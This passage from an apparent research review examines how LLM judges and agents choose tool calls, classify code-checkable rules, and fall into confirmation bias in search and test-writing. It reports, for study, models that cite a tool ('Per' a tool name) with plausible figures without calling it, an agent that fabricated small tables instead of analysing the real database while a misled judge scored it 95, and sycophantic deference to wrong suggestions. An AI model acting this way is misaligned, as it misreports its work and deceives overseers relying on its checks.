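| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

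Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding when to search. GPT-5.5 did decide, and searched on about a third of the cases, but this did not improve its results. Forced search improved GPT-OSS-120B's results on 44% of the 350 descriptions where it had done poorly or middlingly without search, but worsened them on 32% of the 150 where it had already done well.

Some of these differences would appear even if search had no effect, because answers selected for a high score tend to score lower on a second attempt, and low-scoring ones tend to rise. For the same reason, some of the tool's apparent benefit in the hindsight column comes from lucky runs, so the true gap between these models' choices and good choices is smaller than it appears in the table.

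Other tests have found that models choose poorly when deciding whether to call a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares whether a model called a tool with whether that model needed one. The two differed on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

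A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it needs help than what the model reports. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from this activity whether a model would fail without help. For most models, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own report. Using it to decide when to search raised Mistral's score on the description task from 0.70 to 0.79, but the same method lowered Mistral's score on a set of difficult arithmetic problems with a calculator from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a call would help was harder than predicting need, because whether a call helps also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

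### Skipped calls and needless calls in newer models

A single accuracy score can't show whether a model calls tools too rarely or too often. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the two errors separately. Its tests cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property, with nine simulated tools for each field. In 750 tasks, the model needs a value that only a tool can supply, such as a current share price. The other 250 are control tasks that need no tool, such as explaining how regular investing works. Soni tested 19 models as general agents, not as judges, so the rates below may differ when the same models grade work.

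In the 750 tool tasks, the simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember, so an answer that repeats the remembered value after a call counts as ignoring the result. A fixed program and two language models each label every run, and the majority label is used. The first three columns below are percentages of the tool tasks, and the last is a percentage of the control tasks.

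| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Made a needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 98.4 |

In 18 of the 19 models, the most common failure on the tool tasks was skipping a needed call. Needless calls were rare except in the two Llama models, which called tools for most of the control questions and still skipped more than a fifth of the calls they needed. Size doesn't explain the needless calls, since Qwen2.5 72B is about as large as the bigger Llama model and made none.

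The "skipped" column probably includes some runs in which the model called the wrong tool. Soni told both labelling models to count a run as a skip if the model never called the *expected* tool, even if it called another of the nine. The two labelling models can outvote the program, which checks only whether the model called any tool. We therefore can't tell from the column how often models called no tool and how often they called the wrong one.

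The low rates of needless calls also need careful interpretation, because a model can avoid such calls in this test by following a list in its instructions, without working out whether a tool would help. The finance instructions, which Soni prints in full, tell the model to call a tool for any specific value and never for a conceptual question. They also list typical openings of conceptual questions, such as "Explain X". Findeis and colleagues' judge had no such list and ran tools on a quarter of the chat and safety pairs.

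Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no working tool calls on the tool tasks, though the test software may have failed to recognise one model's calls. Some of their answers still opened with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible figure. A judge that did this would appear to have made a check it had skipped.

### Telling which rules code can settle

A judge that can run code also has to recognise which requirements code can test. A program can check that a company has kept its logs for 24 months by comparing dates, but it can't check that a disclosure is "adequate" until someone decides what that means. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examined whether language models can tell these two kinds of requirement apart. In the main test, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each classified 832 requirements as ones that a fixed procedure can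 settle or ones that need judgement.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 requirements taken from the European Union's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 requirements as ones that code could settle, while Llama classified 145 that way.

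Using a language model for a question that code could answer wastes a call, while using code for a question that needs judgement leads to false acceptances. Rhodes gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. If the system gives that question to code, the code may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice that materiality was never assessed. A more accurate judge would not help, because the question never reaches the judge.

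No model was consistently the least likely to assign to code a requirement that needed judgement. GPT-4o did so for just 1% of such requirements in the regulatory text, but for 71% in a set of 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, the highest rate of the four models. The other three also made this mistake more often on the agent's rules. One of these rules forbids the agent to set a field named `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Code can read the field, but the agent fills it in, so its value can't confirm that the customer consented.

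The 71% is based on only 24 rules that Rhodes counted as needing judgement, and 20 of those are mixed, with one part for code and one for judgement. If the mixed rules are counted as checkable instead, only four of the 24 remain. The reference labels for the regulatory text also came from a language model. However, on 53 FINRA rules that a person sorted without seeing the models' answers, GPT-4o was again the least likely to assign rules to code, and agreement between the models was again low. Every model tended to send checkable rules in that set to a judge, so the tendency to assign too many rules to code doesn't hold for all kinds of text.

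More detailed instructions made the models agree but did not make them reliably correct. After Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the models agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory requirements that had previously divided them. They were correct on 57.7% of these, whereas a system that assigned all 71 to code would have been correct on 74.6%. A small reasoning model did no better, wrongly assigning to code 92% of the agent rules that needed judgement. It has only 14 billion parameters, however, so this result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

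Rhodes's alternative is to write the proposed check and test it. The system accepts a check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write, its result changes when the relevant values change, and its result stays the same when the record is reworded. On the agent's rules, this procedure accepted 20 checks, 3 of them for rules that needed judgement. Accepting every rule that all four models called checkable would have let through 41 rules, 7 of them by mistake. The error rates are nearly the same (15% and 17%), so the stricter test makes fewer mistakes mainly because it leaves more rules to a judge.

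### Training a judge to use code

Findeis and colleagues relied on instructions to guide the choice of tools. Xu and colleagues trained it instead. Their judge, TIR-Judge, is a small model from the Qwen3 family that can write and run Python before it gives a verdict. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 sets of responses, covering maths, programming, instruction-following, general helpfulness and safety. Each verdict earned a reward R:

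```
R = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × conditions met)
```

The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict that meets all the conditions, 0.1 for a correct verdict that breaks any of them, and 0 for a wrong verdict. It must give its verdict in the right format, run code at most three times, and write code that runs without errors. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, it must not run code at all. Running code on a safety prompt therefore reduces the reward for a correct verdict from 1 to 0.1.

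The reward has no matching penalty for skipping a check. On a maths problem, a judge that guesses correctly without running code appears to earn the full reward, since it has written no faulty code and stayed within the limit. The reward encourages tool calls only to the extent that they make the judge right more often. One version of the training also favours fewer calls, because it collects the judge's own successful runs and trains on only the shortest, or the one with the fewest calls.

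Without this training, access to code did little to help. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge averaged 65.5% on five sets of response pairs without code and 65.7% with it. With code, its score fell from 61.3% to 52.5% on a harder set of instruction-following pairs, and from 60.8% to 54.9% on pairs of programs. After training, the model with code scored 75.7%, 68.9% and 69.3% on these three tests.

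In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. The trained judge ran a few lines of Python and found 58 Os in one response and 60 in the other. It also found that the second response was not all in capitals, so it chose the first. The untrained judge tried to count without running code and got 23 and 20. It then wrote that the response with 20 contained more, and chose that one.

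Training alone might account for some of the improvement, so Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same data with code switched off. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

The researchers set the rule against running code on safety and helpfulness prompts, and they applied it to whole categories. A helpfulness prompt may include a sum or a word limit that code could check, and a maths problem may be so easy that code adds only risk. The accuracy figures don't show whether TIR-Judge learned to make such distinctions within a category. To find out, someone would need to run it on each prompt with code forbidden and with code required, as Wu and colleagues did for search, and compare the results with its own choices about when to run code.

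## Searching for evidence with a wrong answer in mind

A judge that searches for evidence must choose how to word its query, which results to open and when to stop. It usually makes these choices with an answer in mind, because the work it is grading already contains one. If that answer is wrong, the judge may search in a way that turns up mostly support for it, or may find opposing evidence and discount it. Both are forms of confirmation bias, which can also affect the tests a judge writes for a program.

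In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tracked these choices in ten models that searched small collections of fictional documents. The models were answering questions rather than grading work, but in the main test the user names an answer, admits to being unsure and ends with "can you check?" A judge gets much the same request when it must decide whether an agent's answer is right.

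### A wrong suggestion and eight tool calls

A program generated each collection, or "world", by filling templates with invented names and dates. The names are invented so that models can't rely on remembered knowledge, which can cause separate errors. A world has 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. One question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents in each world support the right answer (here Dagny Vantiel) and three support the wrong one (Maren Corvane). The documents supporting the right answer are records from the time, while those supporting the wrong one are later attributions, so a careful reader has a reason to prefer the right answer. The program labels each document with the answer it supports, but the models never see the labels.

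Each model could search by keyword or open a document in full. A search returned up to three results, each with a title and a snippet of about nine words. The model could make eight calls in total, counting both searches and opened documents, before it had to answer. Xiao and Yu ran each model on the same 200 worlds, once with the question alone and once with the wrong suggestion added, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the suggestion. Other language models graded the answers.

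The suggestion lowered the accuracy of both of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by more than 40 points. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and the confidence intervals make a loss of more than 2 points unlikely for any of them. Claude Fable 5, the tenth model, returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

In the table, "right evidence" means at least one document that supports the right answer. The number before each arrow is the percentage of runs with the question alone, and the number after it is the percentage with the wrong suggestion added. The last column includes only runs in which the model had opened the right evidence.

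| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved right evidence | Opened right evidence | Gave the wrong answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76 → 21 | 76 → 21 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76 → 35 | 76 → 33 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76 → 66 | 58 → 26 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76 → 75 | 75 → 68 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76 → 75 | 76 → 74 | 1 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75 → 75 | 75 → 74 | 5 → 18 |
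| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 76 → 76 | 74 → 75 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none detected | 80 → 81 | 77 → 78 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 77 → 79 | 77 → 77 | 0 → 0 |

Correct suggestions raised accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points for Luna, while wrong ones lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points. At those rates, suggestions help on average only if more than about 59% of them are correct. A judge that behaved like Luna would reject correct work less often and accept wrong work more often, so it could look better on a test set of mostly good work.

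Xiao and Yu point out that their result could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or a learned tendency to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried to separate the tendency to please from the other two explanations in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). They added a user's wrong claim to multiple-choice questions and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The claim shifted answers about as much in both cases, but it shifted them more when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. This suggests that models treat the claim as evidence and give it too much weight. If so, a wrong answer in an agent's report could mislead a judge even if no user had endorsed it.

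Being able to search seems to protect some models. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' claims in a test by Shapira and colleagues, where it had no tools. In another test, where it could search, a wrong suggestion did not measurably hurt its performance. But the two tests differ in other ways, and half of the claims behind the 78% were correct.

### Evidence never retrieved, left unopened or overruled

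The two GPT-5.6 models lost accuracy almost entirely because of what they searched for. Sol retrieved the right evidence 41 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by about as much. When it opened a document supporting the right answer, it never gave the suggested wrong one, so reading documents better would have recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

This happened because the models searched for the name the user had suggested. Sol included that name in 15% of its queries when the user hadn't suggested it and in 68% when the user had. For Luna, the share rose from 14% to 79%. Opus 5 used the name far less, in 29% of its queries, up from 16%. A keyword search favours documents that contain the query's words. Since a page holds three results and each world has three documents supporting the wrong answer, one query containing the name could fill the page with them. The share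 of Luna's result pages that leaned towards the wrong answer rose from 40% to 84%.

Xiao and Yu therefore can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from the mechanical effect of repeating a name. A search engine that matches meaning rather than keywords might return documents on both sides for the same query. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used such an engine to search about 100,000 documents. The wrong suggestions were mostly answers that the model itself had given without searching. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano, found the pages containing the right answer at least as often with a wrong suggestion as without one (51% against 50% for Qwen3.5, and 31% against 25% for Nemotron). They still gave the wrong answer more often when it had been suggested (10% of runs against 2% for Qwen3.5, and 21% against 3% for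 Nemotron). The retrieval loss may therefore depend on keyword search, although these two models were not the ones with the largest loss.

When a wrong answer was suggested to Qwen3-Next, its search results included a document supporting the right answer in 66% of runs, but it opened one in only 26%.

Brown and colleagues describe a similar failure by a judge. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it built its own tables of 12 rows and analysed those instead. The judge requested a listing that showed both sets of tables. When the judge had no note about an earlier review, it queried the large tables, saw the mismatch and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When it had a false note saying that the work was complete, it counted the 12 rows, stopped after 11 tool calls instead of 30, and gave a score of 95. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created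 the data itself, but called this a minor concern.

Most of the accuracy that Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost came from runs where they had opened the right evidence. GLM-5 opened it almost as often as before but then gave the suggested answer in 25% of those runs instead of 1%. That added about 35 wrong answers in 200 runs, which accounts for most of the 21 points it lost. MiniMax opened the right evidence somewhat less often and answered against it more often. Its wrong answers after opening the evidence rose from about 34 to 61, which accounts for roughly 13 of the 21.5 points it lost. These counts are approximate because Xiao and Yu counted any incorrect answer that mentioned the suggested name as following the suggestion.

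A wrong suggestion can lower a model's accuracy even when the model doesn't search. Pagadala and colleagues tested four open-weight models without tools, giving them passages that contained the right answer. When the conversation already included the model's own earlier wrong answer, stated with confidence, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16 points and that of the other three by 2 points or less. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 33 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 13. Among the questions that gpt-oss-120b had answered correctly without the user's claim, it now declined to answer 34 and repeated the wrong answer on 19. A judge that declined would leave the work ungraded rather than accept a wrong answer.

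### Which result comes first

Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query, so the top result need not be the most reliable. Xiao and Yu tested the effect of order using documents that disagree about facts such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003. The first search always returned one document with the wrong name, one with the right name and one that named neither. Only the order of the first two changed. The models could make three tool calls, enough to search once and read two documents. In a comparison without tools, they received the full text of all five documents on the question, with either a wrong or a right one first.

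The first two columns below show how many percentage points more often a model gave the wrong name when a wrong document came first. The third gives the percentage of searching runs in which the model declined to choose. The fourth gives the percentage of wrong answers among runs in which a wrong document came first and the model had opened the right one.

| Model | Order effect, searching | Order effect, all evidence supplied | Declined to choose | Wrong after opening the right document |
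|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | -1.0 | 41 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89 | 4 |

Document order affected all nine models when they searched, but only Qwen3-Next when they had all the evidence. Fable 5's result is uncertain because some of its responses are missing. Even Opus 5, which had resisted the wrong suggestion, gave the wrong name 26 percentage points more often when the wrong document came first. It opened the right document in 58 of those 200 runs and never gave the wrong name in them, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the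 wrong name in 66% of them. The small effect on GLM-5 is weak evidence of resistance, because it declined to choose in 89% of runs.

The contrast between the first two columns probably exaggerates the danger of searching. The full set of documents favours the right answer by three to two, but a model that opens one document on each side has a tie. In the printed example, the two snippets differ only in the name, so their order may break the tie. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions offer different evidence. Order can also matter without a search. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models answering questions from retrieved passages gave early evidence so much weight that later reasoning could not undo its effect.

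A judge may read the wrong document first because it starts from the sources in the report it is checking. In the AJ-Bench film example, the judge opened three pages that the agent had linked. If an agent has made a mistake, the pages it linked are likely to support that mistake.

Ranking the right page higher helps only if the judge opens it. Pagadala and colleagues took about 25 questions and put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in only 38% of those runs, and Nemotron in 42%. In a separate test on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of 5 increased the share of right pages found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

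Putting the decisive passage in the model's instructions worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron, compared with an uninformative passage. Nemotron gained less partly because in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and then returned no answer.

### Earlier work on a dead end

A model's earlier attempts can also limit where it looks next. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that take four linked documents to answer. One example is "Which organisation did the curator of the fictional Norwick Trials found?" One trail of documents leads from the curator's delegation to the answer, while another leads from the organising committee to an organisation unrelated to the question.

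Some runs began with a record of ten searches along the dead-end trail, written as though the model had made them. Others began with an equally long record of searches on irrelevant documents. The model could then make 12 calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted the model as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

Qwen3-Next switched in every run that began without a record, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the dead end. The length of the record therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop, and its content for the other 63.5. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches, but still did so in more than 80% of runs. MiniMax always switched, though finding the productive trail doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any model.

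Xiao and Yu also presented the dead-end searches as a summary, describing them either as the model's own work or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching. Judges often begin with the record of another agent's work, so a judge may continue an unproductive search even when told that another agent started it.

In an exploratory version, the models ran the unproductive searches themselves, and the first five result pages always favoured the dead end. Many models stopped before they reached a normal search. Qwen3-Next reached one in only 12.5% of runs, though it nearly always switched when it did. A judge in this position may fail by stopping too early as well as by persisting.

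### Instructions to look for opposing evidence

One remedy is to tell the judge to look for evidence against the answer it has in mind. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes a fact-checking agent whose written guidance requires this search. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models, with the wrong suggestion still in place. The first told the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". The second told it to read "at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen". The table shows the change in points compared with runs that had the wrong suggestion but no added instruction.

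| Model | Search against: accuracy | Search against: opened right evidence | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: opened right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -1.0 | +0.5 | -2.0 | -1.0 |
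| MiniMax M2.5 | -10.5 | +7.0 | -12.5 | +4.0 |

The instruction to search against the leading answer recovered nearly all of Sol's loss. The instruction to read both sides helped the GPT-5.6 models less, perhaps because a model that has seen only one candidate can satisfy it without finding the other. GLM-5 became much more accurate without opening more of the right evidence. Its accuracy rose by more than the suggestion had lowered it. Even without the suggestion, GLM-5 had declined to choose in about a fifth of runs, so the instruction may also have made it more likely to commit to an answer.

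MiniMax opened more of the right evidence but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu do not explain why. The instruction may also work against correct answers. If MiniMax had already settled on the right author, it would have looked for evidence against her, and every world has three documents containing such evidence. These tests were exploratory, but they show that how often a judge opens opposing evidence is a poor measure of whether a remedy works.

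Telling a judge to ignore earlier opinions can also stop it from correcting its mistakes. Brown and colleagues added a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable. With the warning, false notes overturned 5% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But notes that contradicted its wrong verdicts corrected only 12% of them, down from 30%. In many of the corrections, the judge had simply agreed with a note that happened to be right. Across the four judges, about a third involved a better check. In one, an agent had claimed that a director's published list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked the judge, which passed the claim as plausible. After reading a note that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it.

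Another approach is to change the search tool. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) presents a system that reorders search results when the query contains a user's misconception. The system's first five results included passages correcting the misconception as often as a standard method's first ten. This would help most with models that search badly, like Luna, and least with models that overrule what they have read.

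### A fact-checker whose verdicts barely moved

A biased search does not always lead to a biased verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, deliberately biased the searches of HerO, a fact-checking system, and found that its verdicts hardly changed. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, built this four-stage system from openly available models.

1. A language model writes eight imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim.
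2. The system uses the claim and the passages together as a query. A keyword search selects thousands of sentences from a store of web documents, and a search by meaning cuts these to ten. For the second search, the system turns the claim and each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averages the nine lists.
3. A model writes a question for each of the ten sentences to answer.
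4. Another model reads the claim and the ten question-answer pairs, and labels the claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence.

Bakke and Heggelund ran a smaller version of HerO on 500 claims. They told the model in the first stage to write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, and left the other stages unchanged.

The retrieved documents changed considerably. Bakke and Heggelund compared sets of documents using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents in the two combined. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, which they describe as about half the documents being unique to each version. But when two sets are the same size, a similarity of J means that each shares 2J / (1 + J) of its documents with the other. By that formula, the sets here shared 59% to 72%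 of their documents, so 28% to 41% of each set changed.

The verdicts changed much less. Supporting passages raised the share of claims labelled "supported" by 4 points and lowered the share labelled "refuted" by the same amount. In the other two versions, no label's share moved by more than 0.8 points.

These are net changes, so verdicts that moved in opposite directions would cancel out. Bakke and Heggelund follow one false claim, which linked a congressman to hospice fraud, through the original system and all three variants. The four runs gave it three different labels. Refuting passages also lowered HerO's overall score from 0.518 to 0.49 while barely changing the share of each label, which suggests that some individual verdicts changed.

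Even allowing for this, HerO was much more stable than the models that lost 20 to 40 points in Xiao and Yu's tests. One likely reason is that the bias entered HerO only through the query, and the model that gives the verdict never sees the imaginary passages. In the fictional worlds, the same model searches, reads and answers with the suggestion in its context throughout, so the suggestion can still affect the answer after the model has found the right evidence.

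HerO's queries were also less one-sided than they were meant to be. Each query included the claim itself, and a passage refuting a claim mentions much the same people and events as one supporting it. The model also refused to write at least one of the supporting passages for 94 of the 500 claims, including one that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write refuting passages for only two. By contrast, adding a wrong name to a keyword search could fill the results page with documents supporting that name.

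HerO also has no tool calls to limit. It always passes ten sentences to the model that gives the verdict, so that model can't skip opening any of them. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the different documents may have contained much the same information, or that the verdict may have depended on a few key sentences. HerO also labelled about two-thirds of the claims "refuted" in every version, and a strong tendency towards one label would keep verdicts stable whatever the evidence.

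No one has tested these explanations separately, but results from judges with web search suggest that it matters whether the model giving the verdict sees the suggestion. When Brown and colleagues tested judges on AJ-Bench's deep-search tasks, the false expert note stayed in view until the judges gave their verdicts. The note overturned 41 of 113 correct verdicts by Claude Opus 4.7, 30 of 110 by Sonnet 4.6, 15 of 107 by Qwen3-235B and 7 of 109 by GPT-OSS-120B.

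A wrong suggestion had not detectably hurt Sonnet 4.6's performance in the fictional worlds, but there the user was unsure and named an answer that the model could look up. The note claimed an expert's authority and said only that the work had succeeded or failed, so the judge had to find a reason. In one case, an agent had to identify five instruments in New York's Metropolitan Museum and called one a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu. The judge read in an article that an erhu is a kind of huqin and accepted the answer in two of three runs. After a note saying that the work was incomplete, it read the same article and failed the answer all three times.

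## Writing tests that faulty code passes

A judge that can run code often writes its own tests, and its choice of tests can favour one answer, just as its choice of web query can. Suppose an agent writes a function to identify leap years, and it returns `y % 4 == 0`, which is true for every year divisible by 4. The judge tests the function on 2023 and 2024, gets the right answer both times, and passes it. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the function is wrong about 1900.

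The table compares the correct rule with the agent's rule and another plausible mistake.

| Year | Correct rule | Divisible by 4 | Divisible by 4 but not by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not leap | not leap | not leap |
| 2024 | leap | leap | leap |
| 1900 | not leap | leap | not leap |
| 2000 | leap | leap | not leap |

All three rules agree on 2023 and 2024, so those years can't tell them apart. Of these four years, only 1900 separates the correct rule from the agent's, and only 2000 separates it from the other mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of a passed test:

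```
odds that the code is correct, after a pass
  = odds before × P(pass if correct) / P(pass if faulty)
```

Correct code and code with the agent's fault both always pass a test on 2024, so a pass leaves the odds the same. Testing another hundred years that the faulty code gets right would not change them either. Code with the fault always fails a test on 1900, so a pass there rules the fault out. Testing ten random years would probably miss the fault, because the function is wrong about only 3 years in every 400 and the chance of including one of them is about 7%.

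A test also needs an expected value, and the judge can get that wrong too. If it reads the agent's code and works out that 1900 is divisible by 4, it may write a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The faulty function passes this test and a correct one fails it. Researchers who have both a faulty and a corrected version of a program can sort tests into four kinds by running them on both:

| Test | Faulty function | Correct function | Kind of test |
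|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 should be a leap year | passes | passes | uninformative |
| 1900 should not be a leap year | fails | passes | revealing |
| 1900 should be a leap year | passes | fails | endorsing |
| 2023 should be a leap year | fails | fails | wrong on both |

A judge usually has only one version, so it can't sort its own tests this way, and many of them are likely to be uninformative. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), models wrote tests to choose between candidate fixes for a program, and typically fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished right fixes from wrong ones. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found that when valid model-written tests missed a bug, they lacked the specific input that triggers it in about 75% of cases.

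### Wason's number task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspected that each number must be 2 more than the last would hear "yes" to 10, 12, 14 and to every other triple that fitted that guess. Trying 1, 5, 20 would show that the guess was too narrow. The six people who got the rule right on their first attempt had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. For everyone else, the ratio was 0.24.

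Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because each was run with reasoning on and with reasoning off. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, and is told whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but not whether its guess is right. Each model played 80 games.

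A language model turns each guess into a short Python function, and software runs the function on the proposed triple to count confirming and falsifying tests. A test is confirming if the triple fits the guess and falsifying if it doesn't. In one example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times and keeps its guess. The triple 2, 4, 6 would have been a falsifying test, and a "yes" would have ruled out the guess.

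All eleven models proposed more confirming than falsifying tests, with 0.14 to 0.72 falsifying tests for each confirming one. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with higher ratios tended to find it more often. That correlation is weak evidence that falsifying tests cause success. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, yet its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio also pools tests from all games, up to the first correct guess in each, so unsolved games probably contribute the most tests. If a stuck model keeps proposing confirming tests, its failures lower its ratio, in addition to any effect the ratio has on failure.

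Changing the instructions gives better evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from research on people. One was to take a feature of the last triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. The other was to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for all the rest, called "MED", so a triple that broke the hidden rule still fit one of the rules the model was looking for. The paper's headline result, a rise in rule discovery from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the six models with reasoning on, taking both instructions together. Across all eleven models, success averaged 32% without either instruction, 41% with the instruction to try opposites and 37% with the two-rule version. The two-rule version lowered Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10% when reasoning was off.

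Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to imitate proposals made under the opposites instruction, without showing them the instruction. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on proposals from a 32-billion-parameter one found almost three times as many rules as before. Models trained on their own proposals also improved on the Blicket test, in which a player works out which objects switch on a machine. They improved less than they did with an opposites instruction written for that test.

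The training also helped with difficult maths problems when the model could retry up to five times after being told its answer was wrong. With these retries, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of one set and 40% of another, compared with 33% and 30% for the untrained model. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A judge is seldom told that its verdict is wrong.

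### When a confirming test is the informative one

A judge that always tried to falsify its guess, in Wason's sense, would miss the leap-year fault. If the guess is that leap years are the years divisible by 4, a falsifying test is a year that does not fit the guess, such as 2023. No such year can expose the fault, because years not divisible by 4 are never leap years. The fault is exposed by 1900, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year, and 1900 counts as a confirming test because it fits the guess.

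Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha explained why in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). Wason's players usually guessed a rule that was too narrow, so every triple that fitted the guess also fitted the real rule, and only a triple outside the guess could expose the mistake. If a guess is too broad, as "divisible by 4" is, only a case inside it can expose the mistake. The other faulty leap-year rule excludes every century and is therefore too narrow, so it takes a year outside the rule, 2000, to expose it. When a guess and the real rule only partly overlap, a case inside or outside the guess may expose the mistake.

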